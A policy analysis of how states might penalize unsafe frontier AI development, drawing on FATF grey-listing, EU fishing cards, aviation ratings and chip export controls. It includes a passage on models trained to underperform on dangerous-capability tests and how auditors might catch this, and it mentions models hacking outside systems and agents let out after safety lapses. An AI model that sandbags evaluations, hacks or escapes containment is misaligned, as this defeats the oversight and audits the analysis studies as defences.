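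Lifland and colleagues warn that a risk cap would rely on subjective assessments. Companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe. A hostile government could use the assessments against a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Cheating on a compute limit is easier to expose because the rule leaves less to judgment. These dangers are greater between states, since each government would expect the other's assessors to favor their own side.

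### How far the estimates agree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify AI risks. It reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025, in which they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards, the average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the risks.

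The panel's highest average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and self-replication, which overlap heavily with the proposed red lines. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts could be much further apart.

Saeri and colleagues cite far lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap may come from definitions, because one tournament counted only events that killed hundreds of millions of people. Saeri and colleagues also found that their results were within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. But a factor of ten is the difference between a 2% risk and a 20% risk, and a government that had to pay a tax on risk would dispute much smaller differences.

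The survey also gives a rough idea of how much practices matter. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%. This drop of nearly ten points is a better basis for a penalty than the total risk, because it is the part that better practices could remove. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different ones. An inspector needs to know how much a particular precaution reduces the risk at a particular laboratory.

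More detailed models break a danger into steps and ask experts about each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate alone, discuss their largest disagreements, and then estimate again. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed one. One expert, asked how much AI would add to a baseline, apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a number three times lower. Past cybercrime provides some data for estimating this kind of misuse, but there is much less data on AI systems that cross red lines unprompted.

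Few people are qualified to make these estimates. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that useful estimates require experts who know both the relevant field, such as biology or hacking, and how AI developers work. Formal surveys of such experts are expensive. Some participants saw promise in having language models imitate experts, because the models' estimates have closely matched human ones in some studies. This would be cheaper and quicker, but models that agree with human experts will also share many of their mistakes. Neither China nor the US is likely to accept a sanction based on a risk estimate from the other country's model.

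When assessors disagree, the weight given to each can determine whether a company meets a risk cap. Suppose two assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.5% and a third estimates it at 3%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.3%, which is over the 1% limit. If the third assessor's weight is 10%, the average is 0.75% and the company complies. Lifland and colleagues would apply the same weights to every company, which would make it harder to single one out, but whoever sets the weights could still decide whether the whole industry passes.

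For now, risk estimates are probably good enough to identify which dangers deserve attention, but too uncertain to use for setting the size of a sanction. This is another reason to prefer a fixed standard to a tax on risk.

### Yardsticks already in use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose those practices, and gives officials some power to check their claims. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier company. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments decide on stricter rules. The report also says California must strengthen the network of organizations able to evaluate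 models, so verification remains incomplete.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that make the most advanced models promise to assess severe risks, protect their models from theft, report serious incidents and state in advance how much risk they will accept. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue for violations. But because companies set their own risk limits, one that meets a lax limit may look more compliant than one that misses a strict one.

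The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which leaves racing untouched, has the broadest American membership and the weakest enforcement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
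- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord also asks companies to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which is close to one of the proposed red lines. But it isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company could have all four layers and still dismiss warnings if its auditors checked only whether the warnings reached executives, not how the executives responded.

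California, the EU and the White House all judge companies. A penalty on states would have to be based on what the government itself does when a company falls short. The accord would count little in the US's favor, because it gives US officials no new power to stop a dangerous test.

### A rival state as inspector

The NRC licenses nuclear plants, so they can't easily keep its inspectors out. According to the NRC, at least two inspectors will remain stationed at each plant under a revised system announced in March 2026. An American inspector in a Chinese AI laboratory, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, would have no such authority and might be working for an intelligence service.

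Security would be especially hard to inspect. The NRC publishes most of its findings but withholds the details of its security findings so that attackers can't use them. If rivals inspected each other, the inspector would be one of the likely attackers, and could use a thorough report on how a laboratory protects its models to help steal them.

Checking some facts reveals much less. Devices that monitor the connections between computers could show whether a data center is training models or only serving customers, without revealing what the models have learned. Lifland and colleagues also mention cryptographic proofs, which let a company show that a statement about its computing is true without disclosing the data behind it. Software checks of this kind might be enough for monitoring companies, which are unlikely to tamper with their own data centers. A government could open the machines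 or interfere with their manufacture, so Lifland and colleagues think an international agreement would need checks built into the hardware. Engineers still have to develop most of these hardware checks.

AI auditors might help verify safety practices without exposing a laboratory's secrets. A model could read the laboratory's confidential records, answer an agreed question such as whether staff stopped a test after an alarm, and then have its memory erased, which can't be done with a human inspector. But both governments would have to trust the model, and each would suspect the other of having trained it to lie or leak secrets.

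AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its authors present mainly as a recommendation, avoids much of this problem by making all AI research public. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and each can see whether the other is respecting the limits because the research is open. Inspectors also have less to steal when the research is already published. The leading country would have to give up much of its advantage, though, and would probably do so only if it feared the race more than it feared losing.

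Even with full access to declared laboratories, a rival couldn't inspect one it didn't know about. Lifland and colleagues call computing power outside an agreement's monitoring "dark compute". A secret laboratory becomes more valuable if careful inspection slows the declared ones. Inspectors would find it hardest to judge how staff will behave under pressure. A foreign inspector could have confirmed in June that OpenAI had an alarm and people on call to answer it, without learning that those responders would advise letting the test continue.

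Secrecy is another reason to start with a few safeguards that are easy to check. A short list will miss many dangers, but a longer one that depends on judgment would produce more disputed findings.

### What false alarms cost

The original worked example assumed that inspectors never accuse a careful state. Let f be the probability of such a false alarm. A government that cuts safety faces the penalty T with probability d, but it would have faced it with probability f anyway. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes:

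(d − f) × T > G

With G at $50 billion and d at 80%, a false alarm rate of 20% raises the minimum penalty from $62.5 billion to about $83.3 billion. A careful state then expects to lose 20% of that, or $16.7 billion a year, to false alarms.

| False alarm rate | Minimum penalty | Expected yearly loss for a careful state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $62.5 billion | None |
| 10% | $71.4 billion | $7.1 billion |
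| 20% | $83.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 40% | $125 billion | $50 billion |
| 60% | $250 billion | $150 billion |
| 80% | No penalty deters | |

If inspectors wrongly accuse a careful state 20% of the time, its expected loss is about $17 billion, the same as under the crossing-based penalty of $3,333 billion with a 1% yearly chance of a crossing. In this example, a practice-based penalty is fairer to careful states only if the rate of wrongful accusation is below 20%. Losses under the practice-based penalty are also smaller and more frequent, which a government may find easier to bear but harder to forgive.

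False accusations could also outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 inspections are of careful states. Inspectors would then make an average of 18 false accusations for every 8 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of their accusations would be wrong. A few publicized mistakes might make states leave the agreement.

If two separate inspections had to agree, and their errors were independent, they would catch a careless state 64% of the time and wrongly accuse a careful one only 4% of the time. The difference is still 60 percentage points, so the minimum penalty stays at $83.3 billion, but a careful state's expected loss falls to $3.3 billion. The improvement would be smaller if both inspections relied on the same misleading records.

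Rivalry makes both kinds of error more likely. A state that wants to slow a competitor has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence harshly, which raises f. The competitor has a reason to hide evidence, which lowers d. If f rose to 40% and d fell to 60%, the minimum penalty would be $250 billion. Inspectors from countries with no frontier companies might have less motive to exaggerate, although many of those countries depend on the United States or China for trade or security.

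### Passing the inspection without reducing the risk

A government can also make unsafe laboratories look careful. Suppose it could spend $5 billion to make its laboratories satisfy inspectors while they continued to cut safety. It would keep $45 billion of the $50 billion gain. If inspectors then accused it only as often as they accused careful states, no penalty would deter it, because raising the penalty T would hurt careful states just as much. If inspectors accused it 30% of the time and careful states 20% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $450 billion to deter it.

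Companies could game most of the measures in the proposed standards. A company could fill its safety quota with publishable but trivial research, hire an auditor who asks easy questions, or train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could often detect this underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's records. They also propose keeping some tests private so that developers can't prepare for them.

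Nuclear operators have tried milder versions of the same thing. When the NRC labels several findings at a plant with the same underlying cause, they can add up to a "theme" that draws more attention. Some operators began disputing old labels when they saw they were close to a theme, so the NRC set a 30-day limit for objections.

Regulators can also improve safety statistics without any change at the plants. The system announced in March 2026 changes how the NRC evaluates minor problems, so the agency will record fewer findings of very low significance. RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025. This could mean that the plants are safe or that the standard is easy to meet. Governments inspecting their own AI companies would also be tempted to loosen standards,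 and would have the added motive of avoiding sanctions.

The NRC fines plants more readily for deception than for ordinary failings, a practice worth copying. A state that admitted a lapse and fixed it might face only closer inspection, while one that falsified records or punished a whistleblower would face heavy sanctions. This would give states a reason to admit lapses rather than hide them, and falsified records are easier to prove than an unacceptable level of risk.

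Leniency also has a drawback. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the NRC's decision in January that white findings a plant identifies itself will no longer count toward stricter oversight. This gives plants a reason to look for problems. But under the same decision, several white findings no longer add up to move a plant to the next level of oversight. A similar rule for AI would let a developer take many moderate risks as long as each stayed below the threshold. OpenAI's lapses in May, June and early July might each have looked moderate at the time, but it took several of them together to let the agents out.

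## International penalties for weak safeguards and what they achieved

States already penalize one another for weak safeguards in banking, fishing and aviation, often without waiting for a particular crime or crash. These penalties have led many countries to rewrite their laws, but they have had less success with powerful countries. There is little evidence that they reduced the harms they were meant to prevent.

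### How a country gets onto the money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) runs the best-studied of these penalties. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks in 2001. It has about 40 members and no power to make binding rules. But a network of regional bodies commits more than 200 economies to its standards (Zerden, 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*).

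Teams of experts from other countries give each country two sets of ratings. The first covers whether its laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations. The second covers whether those laws work, judged by 11 outcomes such as whether the authorities actually confiscate criminals' money. According to the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country enters a special review if any of these is true:

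- Its laws are at best partially compliant with 20 or more of the recommendations.
- They are at best partially compliant with three or more of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as checking customers' identities.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness is low on at least six of the outcomes.

The country then has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF draws up an action plan with the country, asks its leaders to commit to it, and can put the country on a public "grey list" until it completes the plan. Countries that don't cooperate can go on the blacklist. On October 30, 2026, the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).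 The blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar.

None of these steps requires proof that a terrorist or drug cartel moved money through the country, so this is a practice-based penalty. The FATF can also review a country that stays out of its regional body or won't let its evaluation be published on time. A penalty for unsafe AI development would need a similar rule, or a state could escape it by refusing inspection.

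### What grey-listing costs

Banks often delay payments to and from grey-listed countries, charge more for them, or drop customers there altogether, even though grey-listing doesn't oblige them to stop doing business with a country. They react this way because their own regulators require them to look harder at risky customers and fine them heavily if they don't. The political scientist Julia Morse, author of *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book on the FATF, puts such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021. Banks need a way to tell which customers are risky, and the FATF's list is easy to put into a formula. Morse calls the banks' response "unofficial market enforcement".

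The most cited estimate of the damage comes from an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It compared capital inflows to 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Many other things affect these flows, such as American interest rates and commodity prices, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose controls from 2,842 candidates. On average, inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around the time of grey-listing (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). The fall was split fairly evenly between direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans.

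The 7.6% figure is a share of quarterly GDP, not annual GDP. For a country that produces $400 billion a year, or $100 billion a quarter, it means $7.6 billion less foreign money per quarter. The estimate covers a window from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after it. With other windows, it ranges from 4.8% to 8.2%. Grey-listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual countries could strongly influence the result.

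A newer estimate is much lower. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found that grey-listing reduces inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date the FATF published its decision. Their estimate is lower partly because they wanted to isolate the effect of the formal listing. Banks and investors often know months in advance that a country is doing badly, and their early withdrawals are part of the cost of failing an evaluation, even though the listing doesn't cause them.

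Older studies differ on whether grey-listing has any effect. Kida and Paetzold's review includes a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, a study of payment messages that found 7% to 10% fewer payments to listed countries, and a study by Morse that found a 15% to 16% fall in bank inflows. Grey-listing seems likely to do some financial harm to the average listed country, but 7.6% is probably too high an estimate of how much the listing adds. The threat of listing might also work on governments that merely believe the harm would be large, since few finance ministers would want to test that belief.

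The harm is also hard to undo. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country gets off the list, probably because banks that closed their accounts there have to pay to rebuild the relationships. That would be a drawback in a penalty meant to end as soon as a state improves its AI practices, because governments can lift a tariff in a day but can't make private companies return.

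They also cannot control whom the companies punish. Morse describes how Vanuatu and Nauru temporarily lost nearly all access to international banks, partly because of the cost of money-laundering checks. Just Security reports that grey-listing can lead donors such as the World Bank to treat a whole country as high-risk and slow or halt payments, which hurts charities that had nothing to do with the failings.

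### Laws on paper

The strongest evidence that listing works comes from laws against financing terrorism. Fewer than ten countries had such laws in 2001, according to Morse. About 20 had strong ones by 2009, and more than 100 did by about 2015. The FATF began its current system of lists in 2010. Almost all the countries it listed adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about a quarter of those it didn't list.

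The listed and unlisted countries differed from the start. The FATF listed countries partly because their laws were poor, then told each of them which gaps to close, so one would expect them to pass more legislation. Even so, the listed countries went from behind the others to ahead of them. In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law, while about 20% of the others did. Morse also found that countries that depended more on cross-border banking complied faster, which is consistent with the pressure coming through banks. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending hardly changed after the first grey-listing but fell sharply once the FATF threatened a harsher listing. Local bankers and the remittance industry then pressed the government to change the law.

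There is much less evidence that the laws reduced crime. Morse says that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but warns that a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other precautions too. Nobody has good data on how much money laundering takes place. Zerden points out in a review that Morse's book doesn't test whether the lists reduce illicit finance, and that criminals can move to cryptocurrencies or informal money transfers as banks become stricter.

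Critics therefore accuse the FATF of rewarding countries for merely formal compliance. *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024), a Washington Examiner opinion article that also appeared on the site of a hawkish American think tank, objected that the FATF removed Turkey from the grey list despite concerns about its government's support for Hamas. Turkey had satisfied the FATF's technical requirements, but the article argued that this was not the same as enforcing them.

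The FATF has tried to answer this criticism by rating effectiveness as well as laws. According to FATF (2025), in October 2025 it adopted reports on Belgium and Malaysia, the first from a new round of evaluations that puts more weight on results. But Morse notes that governments don't agree on what an effective law looks like. AI inspectors would have the same problem. They could easily check whether a country has a law requiring companies to contain dangerous tests, but it would be harder to check whether its regulator would order a company to stop such a test.

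### Leniency toward powerful states

The pressure to pass these laws fell unevenly. Most of the countries the FATF lists are in the Global South, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF hadn't listed, were slower to adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing than some listed countries. Nearly every country has formally accepted the FATF's standards, but Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that rich countries are among the worst at screening customers.

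The United States is the most obvious example. Morse points out that its laws on trusts and real estate make it a convenient place to hide money. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but its other ratings were good enough to keep it off the lists. The US later required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

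The FATF has some independence from Washington. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official US allies have appeared on the grey list, along with other countries close to the United States. The process is technical enough that even a powerful member has trouble protecting friendly countries. It is harder to assess whether the FATF would act against a major power, but the case of Russia suggests that it is reluctant to. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FATF barred it from leadership and advisory roles but did not expel it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but, as of October 2026, had not put it on the blacklist despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

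In October 2024, the FATF changed its criteria to prioritize reviews of FATF members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It does not actively review the poorest countries unless they pose a significant risk. The FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of countries with weak administrations that it lists. Its president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, wanted to hold the most developed countries particularly accountable, according to Bloomberg's *Dirty Money Watchdog Signals Greater Scrutiny of Wealthy Nations* (2024). Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in the institute's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), thought the big financial centers should also have to meet higher standards than everyone else.

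Even if the United States were evaluated fairly, it might face little punishment. If grey-listing cut American inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, they would fall by roughly $107 billion to $215 billion a quarter. This is more than the $62.5 billion penalty in the worked example, but the country would lose less than the full amount because much of this money is loans it would have to repay. Lagarda and Verastegui also found the effect mainly in emerging and developing economies. It may be weaker for the United States because banks need dollars, whereas they can stop serving a small country that brings them little business.

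### Yellow and red cards for illegal fishing

The European Union uses access to its market to make other countries police their fishing fleets. Under a regulation that took effect in 2010, the European Commission judges whether a country meets its duties under international law to prevent illegal fishing. If a country's control system has significant flaws, or the country won't cooperate, the Commission can issue a formal warning known as a yellow card. The country then has at least six months to carry out an action plan, according to IUU Watch's *Third country carding* (2016), a guide from a coalition of environmental groups. A country that fails to do so can receive a red card. The EU then refuses fish caught by the country's vessels and bars EU vessels from fishing in its waters (Oceana, 2022).

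The yellow card closely resembles the penalty proposed for AI, because it responds to a government's poor supervision of private companies. It is also easy to issue, and most governments would rather reform than risk the damage from a red card. The Commission issued cards to 23 countries between 2012 and mid-2016, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016). South Korea got its yellow card lifted in 2015 by closing loopholes and revising the law on its long-distance fleet. Thailand, one of the world's largest seafood exporters, rewrote its fisheries laws after receiving a yellow card in 2015. *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing* (Naiki and Rakpong, 2022) traces that process through Thailand's exchanges with the EU.

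Oceana studied four countries that received cards, and all four had begun large improvements within a year, according to a summary by IUU Watch. The Solomon Islands doubled its number of fisheries officers, which should reduce illegal fishing, but illegal catches are much harder to count than officers. Because Oceana set out to highlight cases in which the cards had led to positive changes, these four provide little evidence of how the average country responded.

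Some of the reforms have also proved fragile. The EU lifted Thailand's yellow card in 2019, and in 2024 Thailand's lower house gave initial approval to bills that would loosen the new fishing rules. AI safety practices might be even easier to reverse, since a company can turn off a monitoring system in minutes.

The cards depend on the EU's buying power. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) explain the regulation's influence by noting that the EU is the world's largest trader of fishery products by value. A country that sells its fish elsewhere has less to fear. Cambodia, which exported little seafood to Europe, received a red card in 2014 and still had it a decade later. The Commission had not given China a card by 2025, even though China has the world's largest long-distance fishing fleet and environmental groups have long accused it of illegal fishing.

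### Downgrading a country's aviation regulator

A plane crash on Long Island in 1990 led the United States to look more closely at the safety of foreign airlines. Since 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated the regulators that oversee them. The rating depends on whether a regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The standards require a country to have adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a system for correcting the problems the inspectors find.

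If a country's aviation regulator falls short, the FAA moves the country to Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' planes under US flight numbers. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, it did not accuse any particular Mexican airline of being unsafe. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top category in September 2023.

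The FAA bases this penalty on how well a government oversees its airlines. A freeze on growth does an airline little harm at first and more as its rivals expand, so the pressure builds without further action from the FAA. But the freeze also hits careful airlines, and American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico while their Mexican competitors couldn't. An AI penalty that let companies from the inspectors' own country gain customers would attract the same suspicion of self-interest.

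The European Union has gone further since 2006 by publishing a list of airlines that it bars from its airspace. If it considers a country's regulator too weak, it can ban every airline that the regulator certifies. It did this to Indonesia in 2007, after several crashes, and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. Unlike the FAA's rating, the EU's decision can draw on accidents as well as audits. It is hard to say how much either system has reduced crashes, because flying became much safer in most of the world over the same period.

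In April 2022, both systems penalized a major power, Russia, for letting its airlines fly hundreds of foreign-owned planes without valid safety certificates. Sanctions over the war in Ukraine had led the owners to demand the planes back. The EU put 21 Russian airlines on its list, and the FAA downgraded Russia's regulator. But the EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian planes, so Russia lost almost nothing more. A penalty works only if the target still has access to lose, and in a hostile relationship that access may already be gone.

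### Research money for dangerous biology

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order on research that could make viruses or bacteria more dangerous. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the order would end federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" work in China, Iran and other countries with insufficient oversight. The funding cutoff does not depend on an accident having happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that other countries' oversight must be good enough to ensure compliance with American standards.

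Those standards were due to change. The same order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the main US policy on such research, which dated from 2024. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of pathogen studies in July 2025, but the deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Foreign governments that wanted to satisfy the United States therefore had no settled standard to meet. This is a serious flaw in any penalty based on practices.

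The order also seems unlikely to make foreign laboratories safer. They can lose no more than their American funding, and China can easily pay for its own research. Withdrawing the money may even make things worse, because a funder can impose safety conditions and ask to see results. The order probably makes more sense as a way to stop American taxpayers from funding risky research than as a deterrent.

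### Who should answer for stolen nuclear material?

A much harsher penalty was proposed but never adopted. After the 2001 attacks, American strategists worried that terrorists might steal nuclear material and use it in an anonymous attack. Terrorists have no territory to threaten with retaliation, but the material would have to come from some state. In 2005, the political scientist Anders Corr proposed a "negligence doctrine", which would hold a state answerable if it had failed to guard its material properly. Fear of retaliation would then give governments a reason to improve their security.

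One difficulty was working out which country the nuclear material came from. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) supported developing the best possible tracing methods but called the prospects for deterrence uncertain. Even a perfect laboratory analysis could show only where the material was made, not whether the government had sold it, lost it through carelessness, or lost it despite taking every reasonable precaution.

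Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing in 2008, was more worried about how the threat of retaliation would affect governments that might lose nuclear material. A government that discovered a theft would need to warn other countries at once so that they could help recover the material, but it might keep quiet if admitting the theft exposed it to retaliation. The threat would also make Russia and Pakistan, whose stockpiles caused the most concern, less willing to accept American help with security. Both countries also had nuclear weapons, so they could reasonably doubt that the United States would attack them over lax security.

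Corr's doctrine was a crossing-based penalty with negligence as an added condition. Retaliation would follow only if terrorists struck, so a government confident in its guards would ignore the threat, as with other crossing-based penalties. A practice-based version would have penalized weak security before any theft, but outsiders would have had to inspect some of the world's most secret military sites, which neither Russia nor Pakistan was likely to allow.

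Governments mostly chose to make theft harder. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, the vast majority of nonproliferation work against nuclear terrorism has tried to deny terrorists the means of attack, for example through export controls and physical security. The United States spent years paying for better fences, locks and accounting at Russian nuclear sites. Levi's objection also applies to AI, since the threat of sanctions could discourage disclosures like OpenAI's.

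### Conditions for success, and whether frontier AI meets them

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that public ratings bring market pressure when the assessor is credible and the rated countries compete for money. The other cases suggest a broader set of conditions. The penalizing side needs to control a market that the target can't easily replace, and to judge the target by standards that outsiders can check. The target also needs to be small enough that punishing it does the penalizing side little harm, and to place little strategic value on the practice it has to give up.

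| Penalty | Dominant market? | Checkable standards? | Small target? | Little strategic value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF lists | Yes | Laws yes, results less so | Usually | Usually |
| EU fishing cards | For countries that export to the EU | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
| Aviation ratings | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| US biological research order | Only for countries that need the grants | Not settled | Not China | Depends on the research |
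| Nuclear negligence doctrine | No | No | Not Russia | No |
| Penalty for unsafe AI development | Partly | A few safeguards | Not the US or China | No |

The last condition may matter most. The FATF's harshest measures apply to Iran and North Korea, whose place on the blacklist Zerden calls near-permanent. Both governments use hidden financial channels to evade sanctions and pay for weapons, so they would lose far more by complying than the Philippines would. Bulgaria or Monaco gives up very little of strategic importance by checking bank customers properly, but a government that slows its AI companies to make them safer may believe it is giving up military and economic leadership.

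Frontier AI also clearly fails the size condition, because the most dangerous development happens in the two largest economies. China is much too big to treat like Thailand. The United States runs or strongly influences several of the markets that make the existing penalties work, and no other country could easily exclude it from them. Advanced computer chips come closest to being a market that the target can't replace, since few companies can make them. But this gives the United States and its allies leverage over China without giving anyone comparable leverage over the United States.

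AI comes closest to meeting the condition of checkable standards, provided that inspectors can enter the laboratories and check only a few simple safeguards. They would also have to work faster than inspectors do elsewhere. The FATF's new round of evaluations will take nearly six years, and a country that does badly then has another year before it risks being listed. Vietnam was still on the grey list in October 2026, more than three years after the FATF put it there. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF had just warned Vietnam about slow reform. An AI company could train several generations of models in that time.

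The conditions fit smaller countries much better. A country that imports its chips and hosts data centers for foreign companies has a market to lose and may have little hope of leading the AI race. Penalties like the FATF's could discourage it from taking in companies that want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. They might work best if the people the government listens to were the first to lose money, as happened when Philippine bankers found that their country's weak laws were costing them business.

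## Who could penalize the leading AI powers, and how

The United States and China are the countries most likely to use the unsafe practices that a penalty would target, and each is the country most likely to punish the other. Several proposals describe how states could put pressure on a leading AI power, with means ranging from trade bans to missiles. Some would penalize a country for unsafe practices, and others for simply getting ahead in AI.

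### Market access for countries with certified oversight

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed penalties similar to those already used in finance and aviation. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to hold its developers to international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification, so a country that continued this trade could lose its own certificate.

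The IDAIS scientists' statement has a similar but much shorter clause on market access. It adds two domestic duties that an auditor could check. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross a red line.

Both proposals penalize practices, but they would be very hard to use against the United States. So many American companies use AI that a ban on goods that embody AI would cover much of what the country exports. Other governments would be tempted to ignore the ruling, or to lower the standard until the United States met it. The 2023 proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to military laboratories.

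### Chips in exchange for a mutual slowdown

Restricting sales of advanced chips is probably the best way for any government to hurt a leading AI power without using force. The United States already restricts sales to China, mainly to protect its own lead, so it can't threaten to start doing so if Chinese laboratories are unsafe, but it can tighten the restrictions or offer to lift them.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for tighter restrictions and a deal with China. The deal would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, require tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (using AI to automate AI research). Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that seeking tighter restrictions conflicts with seeking a deal.

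If the United States kept restricting chips, China would be better off refusing a deal in which both countries limit recursive self-improvement. The United States would still have more chips under the deal, and China would give up the chance to put all its effort into AI-assisted research on more efficient algorithms. A breakthrough in that research might let China's small stock of chips do the work of a much larger one. Goldstein and Salib also warn that a Chinese government that expected permanent American supremacy might consider attacking chip factories in Taiwan.

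They propose that the United States let China buy chips on equal terms if China agrees to a mutual slowdown. Until then, the United States would keep its chip restrictions as leverage. The precedent is nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to roughly equal numbers of warheads because neither would accept being dominated.

The current chip restrictions penalize progress, since a Chinese company can't escape them by running safer tests. The deal would make them more like a penalty for development practices, because China would regain access to chips by accepting limits on how it develops AI and would presumably lose access by breaking them. One weakness is that chips keep working after delivery, so if China bought them for three years and then cheated, the United States could only stop further shipments. It would keep more leverage by opening sales in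 stages. The deal also gives China no comparable leverage over the United States, apart from the threat to abandon it.

How much the offer is worth depends on China's own factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use:

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
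|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement of restrictions | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Chinese firms may rent computing power from US cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

If China's chip industry succeeds, strict enforcement would leave the same gap in 2030 as a lenient policy would if the industry did not succeed. A threat that looks severe today could therefore be much weaker in four years.

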